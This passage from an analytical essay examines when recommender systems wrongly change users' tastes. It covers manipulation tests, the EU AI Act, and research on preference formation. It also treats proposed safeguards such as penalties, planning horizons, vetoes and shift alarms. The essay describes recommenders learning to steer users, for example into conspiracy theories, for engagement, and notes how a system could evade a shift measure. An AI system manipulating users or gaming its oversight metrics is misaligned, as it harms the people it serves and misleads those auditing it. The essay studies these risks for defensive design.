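Proving that the condition applies to a particular person may be impossible. Suppose 30% of people with the recommender watch past 2 a.m., compared with 20% of people with a random feed. If the recommender never makes anyone go to bed earlier, it caused one in three of the late viewers to stay up, but we can't tell which ones from the experiment. If it does make some people go to bed earlier, it must have caused more than one in three to stay up, and possibly all of them. The ban also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, and averages may be enough to prove that.

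Susser and colleagues would reject this condition as part of a definition of manipulation, because they think hidden influence interferes with people's choices even when the outcome is the same. There is still a practical case for including it in a law that also requires harm, because it is hard to blame the influence for the harm that followed if people would have done the same thing anyway.

The late-night viewer's case depends largely on whether small harms add up, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* argues that they do. One evening of scrolling may only keep someone from doing their laundry, but over time they may lose years. A court would still have to decide whether autoplay is a manipulative technique. The Act separately bans exploiting certain vulnerabilities, including those due to age, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. A recommender could therefore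 be illegal if it exploited the teenager's immaturity and caused significant harm, but not if it only hastened the end of their interest in pop music.

### The four cases compared

The table shows whether each person would have a complaint under each test.

| Test | Opera lover | Late-night viewer | Partisan | Teenager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Not about autoplay alone | Yes, if someone meant to hide the steering | No |
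| Incentive, intent, covertness and harm | No, without harm | Perhaps of coercion, since autoplay isn't covert | Depends on intent and on whether partisanship is a harm | No, without harm |
| Approval by the earlier self | Unclear, as they had no view on opera | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Approval by the later self | No | Yes | No | No |
| Approval on learning the history | Probably not | Yes | Depends on their reaction | No |
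| Second-order desires | No | Yes | No | No |
| Article 5(1)(a) | No, without significant harm | Unclear, because of the technique and the harm | Unclear, because of the purpose, the decision and the harm | No |

The teenager has a complaint only under the test of whether the earlier self would approve, which is a good reason not to use that test alone. The late-night viewer has a complaint under every approval test, but the manipulation tests are hard to apply to this case because autoplay is so obvious. This suggests that the viewer's complaint isn't about manipulation. A company can wrong people by openly profiting from a weakness, and a regulator who looks only for hidden influence may overlook that wrong.

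The tests give the most conflicting results for the partisan, and some of the conflict depends on facts that researchers could discover. Internal documents might show that engineers knew the recommender was narrowing people's news and decided not to tell them, in which case the partisan could complain of hidden influence. The disclosure experiment might show that most people in the partisan's position stand by their views after learning how they formed them. Both could be true, and the company would then have manipulated the partisan into views that the partisan can still call their own.

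The opera lover could also have a complaint if an opera label had secretly paid the service to suggest its recordings. They would then be wrong about why the arias appeared, so the influence would be hidden and manipulative. But they would still approve of their new taste and would have suffered no significant harm under the AI Act. The result of Christman's test would depend on whether they could learn about the payment and still want to love opera, as many people probably could.

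## Whether any fact settles which changes are legitimate

More facts could settle some of the disagreements between these tests, but whether they could settle all of them depends partly on where tastes come from. If the opera lover had a taste for opera before hearing any, the recommender either matched it or missed it, but if the taste formed as they listened, the recommender had no earlier taste to match.

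### Discovered preferences

In *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), the economist Charles Plott set out the "discovered preference hypothesis", which holds that people have coherent preferences even when their choices don't show them. As Sugden (2024) explains in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott accepted that biases can influence people who face an unfamiliar task, but argued that with enough practice and incentive they make considered choices that reflect stable preferences. On this view, a recommender changes someone for the better when it moves their choices towards the ones they would eventually settle on, and there is a fact about what those choices are, even if it is hidden. The model described earlier, in which consumers estimate their own fixed tastes, rests on the same assumption.

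Most of the evidence comes from gambles, because researchers can easily check whether choices between them are consistent. People tend to give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. In an experiment with 62 participants, *Subjective probability weighting and the discovered preference hypothesis* found that repeated choices brought these weights closer to the true probabilities, but only when participants saw the result after each choice.

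In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) found that people's choices can become more consistent without any feedback. They had 308 people choose from 15 sets of lotteries, five times each. In the last round, the choices of 57.5% of participants fitted a single ranking of the lotteries, nearly twice as many as in the first.

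Other results go against Plott's hypothesis. In tests run in the late 1990s and early 2000s, Sugden and three colleagues found that people often kept violating the standard theory of rational choice after repeated, paid experience, sometimes in a market. Ferreira and Gravel (2024), in *Revealing preference discovery*, call the evidence mixed.

People can become more consistent without discovering a preference they already had. Suppose a participant has no view about two lotteries, picks the safer one on a whim, and then adopts "take the safer one" as a rule. Their later choices will be consistent, even though they had no preference to discover.

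Ferreira and Gravel work out what discovery would imply for choices made in a known order. In their models, people have a definite preference between two options only after trying both. They may reverse their choices before that point but not afterwards. A listener who has tried both jazz and opera but keeps switching between them when offered the same slate would not fit these models. A listener who stops switching would fit, whether they discovered a taste they already had or formed it on first hearing.

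### Constructed preferences

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews evidence that people often make up their preferences while someone is asking about them. Much of it concerns preference reversals, in which people rank the same options differently depending on the question. In 1973, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic reported a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino that used pairs of bets like this one:

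- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Gamblers choosing between a safer bet and a long shot, each worth 9 chips on average, picked the two about equally often. But when they had to name their lowest selling price for each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot, as did 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet.

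Slovic's explanation is that asking about price draws attention to the amounts of money, so people start from the 79 chips and don't adjust far enough for the small chance of winning them. In a later study, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of cash.

The effect also appears outside gambling. In one study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. In *The construction of preference* (2006), a collection of this research, Lichtenstein and Slovic ask in what sense preferences exist if different ways of asking produce different rankings.

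In 1979, Plott and David Grether listed thirteen possible faults in the psychologists' work on preference reversals and designed experiments to remove them, but the reversals remained. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This result fits both Plott's and Slovic's accounts, because Plott could say that practice had uncovered people's real rankings, and Slovic could say that the penalties had taught people to make their answers match.

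Choosing can also change what people like. According to research reviewed in *Constructive Alignment*, people often value an option more after choosing it, and the rejected option less, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A listener who picks jazz from a slate almost at random may then like jazz slightly more because they picked it. The listening tests proposed earlier could have the same effect. This wouldn't spoil a randomised comparison, since both groups take the tests, but it means a first survey isn't a clean record of existing tastes.

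Slovic limits his claim about constructed preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. Someone who has drunk coffee every morning for twenty years doesn't need to construct an opinion of it. The claim more plausibly applies to the opera lover's response to a first aria and the partisan's views on a new political issue.

In emails that Sugden published, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman took a position between Plott's and Slovic's. He thought that people who give conflicting answers can sometimes tell which one better expresses their "true self", such as the answer they give when calm. He had informally asked people whether they would buy a theatre ticket after losing one, and whether they would buy one after losing the same amount of cash. People asked about the lost ticket first often said no and then yes, while people asked about the cash first said yes both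 times, which suggested to Kahneman that they trusted the "yes" more. But when people gave conflicting answers about a policy described in terms of lives saved and then lives lost, they were dumbfounded, and neither answer seemed truer to them.

If Kahneman was right, there is a fact about what some people really want, but no such fact for people who have no answer to that question themselves. The late-night viewer would probably trust the judgement they make at noon, but it is much less clear when the partisan is most truly themselves. Sugden doubts that people think in terms of true selves as often or as consistently as Kahneman believed.

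Knowing whether people discover their preferences, as Plott argues, or construct them, as Slovic argues, would not settle which changes are legitimate. A service could use lies to lead someone to music they had always been disposed to love. And if people construct their tastes, it doesn't follow that every way of influencing the construction is acceptable. Slovic thinks a good method for helping people form preferences has to be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness.

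### A decision problem with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues assume that we know exactly how a person would judge every action in every state of mind, and how each action would change that state of mind. They then ask whether this knowledge is enough to show what an AI system should do.

Their starting point is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a problem in which a system acts step by step. It has one reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation. Carroll, Foote and colleagues replace it with a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

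- *S*, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible states of the person's mind
- *A*, the actions the system can take
- *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that action *a* will lead from world *s* and mind *θ* to world *s′* and mind *θ′*
- *R_θ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the value that a person in state of mind *θ* gives to action *a* when it leads from *s* to *s′*

A policy π is optimal for one state of mind *θ* if it maximises the expected total

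E[Σ *R_θ*(*s_t*, *a_t*, *s_{t+1}*)]

Here *θ* stays fixed, so the whole history is evaluated from one state of mind, including the steps at which the person is in a different one. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal for every state of mind the person could reach.

The main example is Bob, who has never wanted to see conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. The original Bob values doing nothing at +10 and the conspiracy content at −100. Bob the conspiracy theorist values doing nothing at −100 and the content at +100. Over three steps, the totals are:

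| Who judges | Never show the content | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| The original Bob, judging every step | +30 | −300 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist, judging every step | −300 | +300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +30 | +100 |

The two Bobs give opposite verdicts, so the problem is normatively ambiguous. In the last row, Bob dislikes the content the first time (−100) but enjoys it the next two times (+100 each), for a total of +100. A recommender trained for long-term engagement maximises a total like this one, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Over two steps, showing the content would score 0 and doing nothing would score 20, so changing Bob scores higher only if the system plans at least three steps ahead.

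### The same numbers with a different story

Most people will side with the original Bob. But Carroll, Foote and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she values being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at +100. She also then wants the trainer to nudge her when she is tired in future, although she knows she won't want it at the time.

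Diana and Bob have the same numbers, and their states of mind change by the same rules. Yet many people would side with the later Diana, or at least hesitate. Suppose the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. Any rule that takes only the numbers as input must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

This argument also applies to the invented user in the first section who became enthusiastic about unfamiliar material. The example didn't specify the material, and the arithmetic would be the same whether it was opera or conspiracy theories. Even with a perfect log and a perfect model of how users change, a researcher would still need to know what the user was watching.

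One could argue that if the original Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should value the content at −1,000, and changing him would no longer increase the total value over three steps. Carroll, Foote and colleagues answer that the later Bob could then raise his own numbers, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding up the judgements of different selves also assumes that they use the same scale. Clicks alone can't establish this because they don't show how strong a preference is.

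Another suggestion is to treat Bob's state of mind as part of the world and write a single reward function that takes it into account. But that function still has to specify whose judgement counts when the two Bobs disagree. If it uses Bob's judgement at each step, a recommender optimizing it will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, as in the last row of the table.

A defender of Plott's view might appeal to a third Bob, who is calm, fully informed and free of bias. Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that such a Bob exists, and point out that we couldn't consult him even if he did. We also couldn't reliably work out his preferences from the real Bob's behaviour, since we would first need to know which of Bob's choices were mistakes. Earlier work they cite shows that we can't in general learn people's biases from their behaviour.

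### Facts that the numbers leave out

The most promising reply is that Bob's and Diana's cases differ in ways that the model omits. Conspiracy videos typically give people false beliefs, whereas Diana needn't believe anything false to want to exercise. The model can't show this difference because *θ* combines preferences with beliefs and emotions.

Researchers can check whether the videos made false claims, whether Bob believed them, and whether he loses interest once he accepts that the claims are false. They can also check for hidden purposes, as described earlier. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that a system could judge outcomes by what people would want if their beliefs were correct, but note that using this standard is itself a moral choice. It is, though few people would object to that choice in Bob's case.

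There is also wide agreement about many real cases. *Constructive Alignment* points out that institutions shape preferences on purpose when schools teach fairness and self-control, or when health services treat addiction. Hardly anyone thinks such influence is wrong simply because it changes what people want. Agreement doesn't prove a judgement is correct, since whole societies have agreed on things they later rejected. But a regulator deciding about secret payments or fabricated news stories doesn't need a theory that also covers Diana's case.

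### Changes that people can't judge in advance

Some changes are hard to judge even when nobody has lied or hidden anything. *Choosing for changing selves I*, an essay on decisions that change what a person values, contrasts taking an umbrella with adopting a child. People deciding whether to take an umbrella can weigh the chance of rain against how much they mind getting wet or carrying something. Adopting a child may change how much people value the things they weighed when deciding.

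The philosopher L. A. Paul calls such events transformative experiences. They teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and they change what people care about. Someone who has never been a parent can't fully know what it would be like, and becoming one may change their priorities. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, Paul argues that there is no rational basis for choosing whether to become a different self.

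Learning to love opera raises a version of this problem, though usually a milder one. Before the change, a listener couldn't give an informed opinion about whether the service should lead them to opera, because they didn't know what loving it was like. Afterwards, they could judge only as someone who already loved it. Knowing more about the recommender would help them decide whether they had been tricked, but not whether their earlier or later outlook should count.

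Always trusting the earlier self doesn't solve this problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to hate the life. An assistant that served only his original ideal would make him a poet and keep encouraging him, without needing to lie, even though he would wish every day that it hadn't.

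The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that people facing such decisions take a weighted average of what their different selves want. In Bob's case, leaving him alone is the better choice only if the original Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. The threshold is the same for Diana, so anyone who wants to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana must weight the original Bob and the original Diana differently, for reasons other than the numbers. Paul did not find Pettigrew's approach convincing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider it a significant step forward but think choosing the weights remains difficult.

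### No answer in the log, or no answer at all

Carroll, Foote and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to act for people whose preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help each other acceptably without a complete theory. For example, a good friend might drag Diana off the couch and would not send Bob conspiracy videos.

This is a fair reason not to despair, but a friend knows what the videos claim and whether Diana is lazy or ill, can see her reaction, and will hear about it if the nudge was unwelcome. A recommender that learns only from clicks has none of this information. People's ability to help each other acceptably therefore suggests that workable standards exist, but not that a system could learn them from engagement data.

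Someone who says there is "no ground truth" about which changes are legitimate may mean only that the answer isn't in the log. The argument from Bob and Diana supports this claim, and it allows that each case has a single correct answer. Two opera lovers could have identical logs even if an opera label had secretly paid to have its recordings recommended to one of them. A researcher who found the contract would know that only that listener had been deceived.

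The stronger claim is that some cases have no correct answer, whatever anyone finds out. The evidence for constructed preferences partly supports this, because if a person had no settled taste before, there is nothing to judge the change against. But it doesn't establish the claim, because the change could still be wrong for other reasons, such as deception.

A better test case would be a partisan who has heard nothing false, knows exactly how the feed works, would have refused the change beforehand and endorses it now. People who agreed on all these facts might still disagree about whether the service had wronged the partisan. More data about the partisan probably wouldn't end their disagreement, though the disagreement wouldn't prove that there is no answer. Researchers who call such a change harmful should therefore state whether they are relying on the partisan's earlier or later judgement,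 and which baseline they used to measure the change.

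## Training recommenders to avoid suspect shifts

Companies have to train recommenders even though people disagree about which changes of taste are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious method in which designers name a few shifts they trust, called safe shifts, and penalise the recommender during training for moving users away from them. The designers assume only that nothing will go too badly wrong while users' tastes stay near the trusted ones, so they don't have to define a bad shift.

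Carroll and colleagues suggest two safe shifts: users keep their initial tastes, or their tastes change as they would with a random feed. Both baselines have the weaknesses described earlier, and no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete. The method will therefore penalise some harmless changes, which they accept for the sake of caution.

### The penalised objective

The penalty uses the distance *D* introduced earlier:

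*D* = Σ E[*x_t*·*u_t* − *x_t*·*b_t*]

This is how much more users value their choices, *x_t*, with their current tastes, *u_t*, than with safe ones, *b_t*. Write *D*₀ for the distance from first tastes, *u*₀, and *D_n* for the distance from random-feed tastes, *n_t*. The recommender then learns to maximise

Σ E[*x_t*·*u_t*] − ν₁*D*₀ − ν₂*D_n*

The first term is total engagement, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the size of the penalties. Substituting the definition of *D* and regrouping gives

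Σ E[(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)·*x_t*·*u_t* + ν₁·*x_t*·*u*₀ + ν₂·*x_t*·*n_t*]

The penalised recommender therefore maximises a weighted sum of three scores for the same choices, one for each set of tastes. Carroll and colleagues weight the three equally by setting ν₁ and ν₂ each to one third. If ν₁ and ν₂ add up to 1, the user's current tastes get no weight. A reimplementation should subtract the distance, as in this derivation, because the pseudocode in the paper's appendix adds it, which would reward shifts.

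An invented listener shows how the penalty works. Two numbers describe the listener's tastes, one for jazz and one for pop. They start at (0, 1), so they love pop and are indifferent to jazz. With a random feed, they would reach (0.6, 0.8). A jazz track is (1, 0) and a pop track is (0, 1). Consider one choice under each of two recommenders:

- A steering recommender has moved the listener to (1, 0), and they choose a jazz track.
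- A gentler recommender has let them reach (0.6, 0.8), as a random feed would, and they choose a pop track.

| | Steering | Gentler |
|---|---|---|
| Value under current tastes | 1 | 0.8 |
| Value under first tastes | 0 | 1 |
| Value under random-feed tastes | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| *D*₀ | 1 | −0.2 |
| *D_n* | 0.4 | 0 |
| Penalised score | 0.53 | 0.87 |

The steering recommender wins on engagement, by 1 to 0.8, but loses once the penalties count.

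### Changes of taste that cost nothing

*D* compares how much the user values the items they choose, not their tastes, so it misses some large changes in taste. A track that mixes jazz and pop equally, at (0.71, 0.71), is worth 0.71 to both a pop lover with tastes (0, 1) and a jazz lover with tastes (1, 0). A recommender could turn the first into the second without increasing *D*₀, as long as the listener chose only such tracks along the way.

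*D* can also be negative, as in the table, when people value their choices less than they would have under the safe tastes. Negative amounts cancel positive ones elsewhere in the sum, and they can also hide a problem themselves. Suppose a listener's favourite song was at first worth 1 to them, and would still be worth 1 with a random feed, which would seldom play it. The service has played it so often that it is now worth only 0.2. Other songs are worth 0.7 under all three sets of tastes. The penalised recommender would keep playing the favourite, even though the listener is sick of it, because its three values add up to 2.2 and those of any other song add up to 2.1.

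Carroll and colleagues say designers could easily substitute another measure. The straight-line distance between two sets of tastes is never negative and would register both of these changes. However, it would require good estimates of the user's tastes for things they never choose, and logs contain little information about those tastes.

### Results with simulated users

Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on the simulated users described earlier, whose tastes are points on a circle. They trained four recommenders: two short-sighted ones that considered only the next choice, and two that planned over all ten steps. The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated histories, using the true rules for how the users change.

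| Recommender | Value under current tastes | Value under first tastes | Value under random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but only when measured by the preferences it had induced in its users. The items they chose had almost no value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalised version did far better on both safe measures. Training on the learned user model instead gave a similar result, even though that model misestimated the size of shifts.

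Carroll and colleagues built the environment so that manipulating users would increase engagement. On a platform where steering people brings little extra engagement, there would be less manipulation for a penalty to prevent.

The penalised recommender scores well on measures it was trained on, so its high scores show that the training worked but don't show that users were better off. On average, its users ended up with things they would have liked better at the start. They valued their choices at 5.28 by their current tastes and 6.21 by their initial tastes, so *D*₀ was −0.93.

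The penalty also cut engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

### Planning less far ahead

A simpler idea is to stop the recommender from planning far ahead. Carroll, Foote and colleagues agree that a short horizon removes some incentives to influence people. A recommender that optimizes over only the next five slates can't learn a strategy that takes ten, and it has no time to make up for the reward it loses by showing people things they don't yet like.

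Longer planning horizons give recommenders more incentive to change a person's outlook. Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove this for simple models in which the outcome of every action is certain and a person's outlook can change only once, permanently. If the person would bring in more reward on average after the change than they ever could before it, any recommender that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

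Clickbait is the standard example used to argue against short planning horizons. Suppose an honest headline earns 5 units of engagement and a clickbait headline earns 8, but a user who has fallen for clickbait trusts the feed less, so every later headline earns 2. A recommender that considers only the next response starts with clickbait and earns 26 units over ten slates, while ten honest headlines would have earned 50. One that plans all ten slates shows nine honest headlines and then clickbait, for a total of 53. Carroll, Foote and colleagues find the same pattern in their own version of the example. A recommender that makes a new plan after every slate and always looks at least two slates ahead never uses clickbait, because each new plan postpones it to the final slate.

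Carroll, Foote and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, with some success. But a longer horizon that removes clickbait may also reward the recommender for instilling habits that users later regret. It is not yet known whether real recommenders discover such strategies.

The simulation above is also evidence against relying on short horizons. The unpenalised short-sighted recommender induced a shift of 3.70 relative to the random feed, which is less than half the long-horizon version's 8.58 but still large.

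It is also hard to tell how far ahead a system really plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the whole viewing session would last. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show how a system like this can come to plan ahead without any explicit reinforcement learning:

1. A model predicts total session time for each candidate video.
2. The recommender shows the video with the highest prediction.
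3. Engineers retrain the model on the sessions that result.
4. The new predictions reflect what the recommender tends to show later in a session, so each round improves the whole sequence.

If the predictions are accurate enough, repeating these steps leads to the same policy as long-horizon training. Real predictions are noisier, and platforms filter and reorder their lists, so the effect may be weaker in practice. An auditor should still ask what period the target metric covers, not just whether the company uses reinforcement learning.

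### Removing the reward for changing people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to let a system plan ahead without rewarding it for changing people. Designers mark some parts of the world as "delicate", which the system shouldn't use as a means to an end. For a recommender, the user's tastes would be delicate. A slate of recommendations can lead to clicks directly, because the user likes what it contains, or indirectly, by changing the user's tastes so that they click more later. The recommender is rewarded only for the direct effect.

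For the invented user in the first section, ordinary long-term training credits the recommender with 78 clicks for making them an enthusiast for unfamiliar material and 50 for leaving them alone. A path-specific objective would score the last eighty slates by the tastes the user would have had anyway, at three clicks per ten slates. Those slates would count for 24 clicks instead of 72, bringing the total to 30, so the recommender would score higher by leaving the user alone.

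The resulting system has no incentive to control people's tastes, but it may still change them by accident. If it plays a listener a lot of jazz because they already like it a little, the repetition may make them love it, and nothing in the objective discourages this. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that the approach assumes accidental effects are fairly harmless. They add that this seems not to hold in many real settings, and give a simulated recommender from Farquhar and colleagues' own work as a case where it fails.

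### Eight objectives compared

Path-specific training and Carroll and colleagues' penalty both rely on the tastes users would have had without the recommender. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare this approach with seven others by asking what the best policy under each would do in some simple cases. The table covers three of these cases. In the clickbait case, showing ordinary news counts as inaction. Diana is a tired woman an AI trainer could nudge to exercise, and Derek is Parfit's would-be poet, who would hate a poet's life if an AI assistant pushed him into it.

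| Objective | Tastes that score each step | Derek | Clickbait | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's tastes at that step | Leave alone | Only at the last step | Nudge |
| Final reward | Their tastes at the end | Push until the last step | Avoid | Nudge |
| Initial reward | Their first tastes | Push | Use | Leave alone |
| Natural-shifts reward | Their tastes under inaction | Push | Use | Leave alone |
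| Constrained real-time reward | Their tastes at that step, if the policy doesn't alter how tastes develop | Leave alone | Avoid | Leave alone |
| Myopic reward | Their current tastes, for the next step only | Push | Use | Leave alone |
| Privileged reward | One set of tastes that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Every set of tastes the person could come to have | Leave alone | Avoid | Leave alone |

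Derek's case challenges the hope that natural-shift tastes will keep a system from influencing people. Without the assistant, Derek would go on admiring poets without becoming one, so his natural tastes give a high score to his being a poet. The assistant therefore gets its best score by making him one, which turns him into someone who dislikes every day of it. The objective rewards the assistant for moving Derek away from the tastes used to score the outcome.

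The overplayed song works the same way. The listener's natural tastes still favour it because, with a random feed, the listener would not have heard it often enough to tire of it.

Optimizing real-time reward works well for Derek and mostly avoids clickbait, but it also leads the recommender to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The constrained version prevents this by forbidding the recommender from having any effect on how tastes develop. This constraint is much stricter than a penalty, which enough engagement can outweigh. However, it also rules out helping Diana, and in most of the examples it allows only inaction.

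### Giving every possible self a veto

Carroll, Foote and colleagues' own proposal, the last row of the table, tries to allow some influence without deciding which of a person's selves is right. A policy π is "unambiguously desirable" if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the total value that a person in state of mind θ expects from policy π, and π_noop is the policy of taking no action. A policy passes only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as π_noop. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another.

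The rule sometimes permits influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they took up, but the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all prefer either career to staying undecided. The system may therefore push Taylor towards either one.

Few cases are this convenient. If a listener who doesn't care for opera would even slightly prefer their usual feed to one with arias in it, the service can't suggest arias, no matter how glad the listener would be of them after coming to love opera. Because the rule ignores how strong preferences are, nobody has to compare their strength between selves, but a mild objection from one self outweighs any amount of enthusiasm from another.

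The veto also extends to selves that only manipulation could produce. If a feed could turn someone into a conspiracy theorist, the rule counts that conspiracy theorist's objections even if this never happens. The more a system could change people, the fewer policies are likely to pass. Inaction always passes, and in Bob's and Diana's cases it is the only policy that does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That question is reasonable for a new product but gives little guidance to a company that already runs a music service.

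### Limits on the size and speed of a shift

*Constructive Alignment* proposes fixed limits instead of a penalty or a veto. A recommender may influence tastes, but only up to a point. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance between the user's expected preferences at time *t* under the recommender and under a baseline policy. The recommender must satisfy

Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max at every step

*B* is a budget for total influence over the period, and δ_max is meant to stop preferences from shifting too fast. Δ(*t*) is a distance and can't be negative, so this method avoids the cancelling that affects *D*.

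As written, though, the second limit restricts how far the user is from the baseline at each step, not how quickly they got there. Suppose δ_max is 10 points and each step is a month. One recommender moves a listener's liking for jazz 10 points above the baseline in the first month and keeps it there. Another moves it 2 points a month for five months. Both satisfy the limit. To control speed, designers would need to limit how much the gap changes from one month to the next, which is at most 10 points for the first recommender and 2 for the second.

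The total budget also penalizes lasting shifts most, even when someone has discovered music they will love for the rest of their life. A lasting shift uses up some of the budget every month, so a 10-point shift uses 60 points over six months and 120 over a year. A 10-point craze that passes after a month uses only 10. It is unclear how large the budget should be. *Constructive Alignment* leaves designers to set both limits and reports no experiments.

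Fixed limits have an advantage over a penalty because they rule out larger shifts no matter how much engagement those shifts would add. But shifts within the limits go unpenalized, so a recommender that gains from steering people would probably steer them right up to the limits.

### What a penalty would suppress

The main drawback of all these methods is that they discourage good changes along with bad ones. Suppose a listener values pop at 0.5 under all three sets of tastes in Carroll and colleagues' objective. They value opera at 0 under their initial tastes, but would value it at 0.1 after a random feed and at 0.9 if the service led them to it. With equal weights, opera scores 1.0 and pop scores 1.5, so the penalised recommender keeps recommending pop.

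With a lighter penalty, where each safe score counts less than about 0.44 times as much as the current one, the recommender chooses opera. But the same numbers could describe a service that leads someone to one party's commentators by hiding what it is doing. Any weight that allows the shift to opera also allows this one, because the objective contains only values and no information about how the change happened.

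Education is the clearest case of the problem. Teachers are supposed to change what their students value, and a recommender for a reading app might be worth having only if it did the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that using objectives based on natural shifts means giving up on helping people improve more than they would have anyway. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing an educational system with a human tutor. An app that made children as keen on novels as a good tutor would have would then not be penalised. The paper also acknowledges that inaction is a poor baseline where people's existing preferences are harmful, as with addiction.

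*Constructive Alignment* also requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences should not be expected to grow. This constraint would count against a feed that wins people over with false stories, but not one that introduces them to opera. It can't replace a limit on influence, because a feed can exploit a person's weakness without telling them anything false. It also depends on measuring what users believe, which clicks don't show.

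### Using the measure as an alarm

A company can also measure shifts without penalizing them in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest flagging a policy for investigation when the shifts it induces differ greatly from the safe ones. People can then look at what the recommender showed users and how it persuaded them, which the penalty doesn't take into account. They could approve a shift towards opera and stop one that depended on false news stories.

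A recommender is also less likely to evade *D* by accident if *D* is used only as an alarm. A recommender trained to keep *D* low may learn to cause the changes that *D* misses, such as those with mixed tracks or overplayed songs. Keeping *D* out of training avoids this pressure, although some of it returns if engineers keep adjusting the recommender until the alarm stops. Reviewers can also use several measures at once, including straight-line distance and the listening tests described earlier.

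The difficulty is the number of false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 large shifts are objectionable. An alarm that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others would flag 1,070 shifts, of which only 80, about 7%, would be objectionable. Reviewers couldn't examine every flagged shift on a service with millions of users, and reading individual histories would intrude on users' privacy. They would do better to group similar shifts and examine a sample from each group. They would also need a low threshold when the figures come from a learned user model, which may underestimate large shifts.

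These measures seem better used first as an alarm than as a training penalty, because a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time, while a mistaken penalty removes a good recommendation without anyone noticing. A penalty makes more sense for shifts that reviewers have already found objectionable, or when a recommender changes too fast for people to check it.

Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty only on simulated users, not on a live platform, and the YouTube example concerns longer horizons and clickbait, not a limit on changes of taste. A music service could test the penalty on people by adding a group with a penalised recommender to the experiment outlined earlier. The listening tests would show whether the penalty reduced the induced shift as it did in the simulation. At the end, the service could also play everyone a selection of unfamiliar music and count how many pieces each group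 loved but had never come across, which would roughly indicate how much discovery the penalty had prevented.
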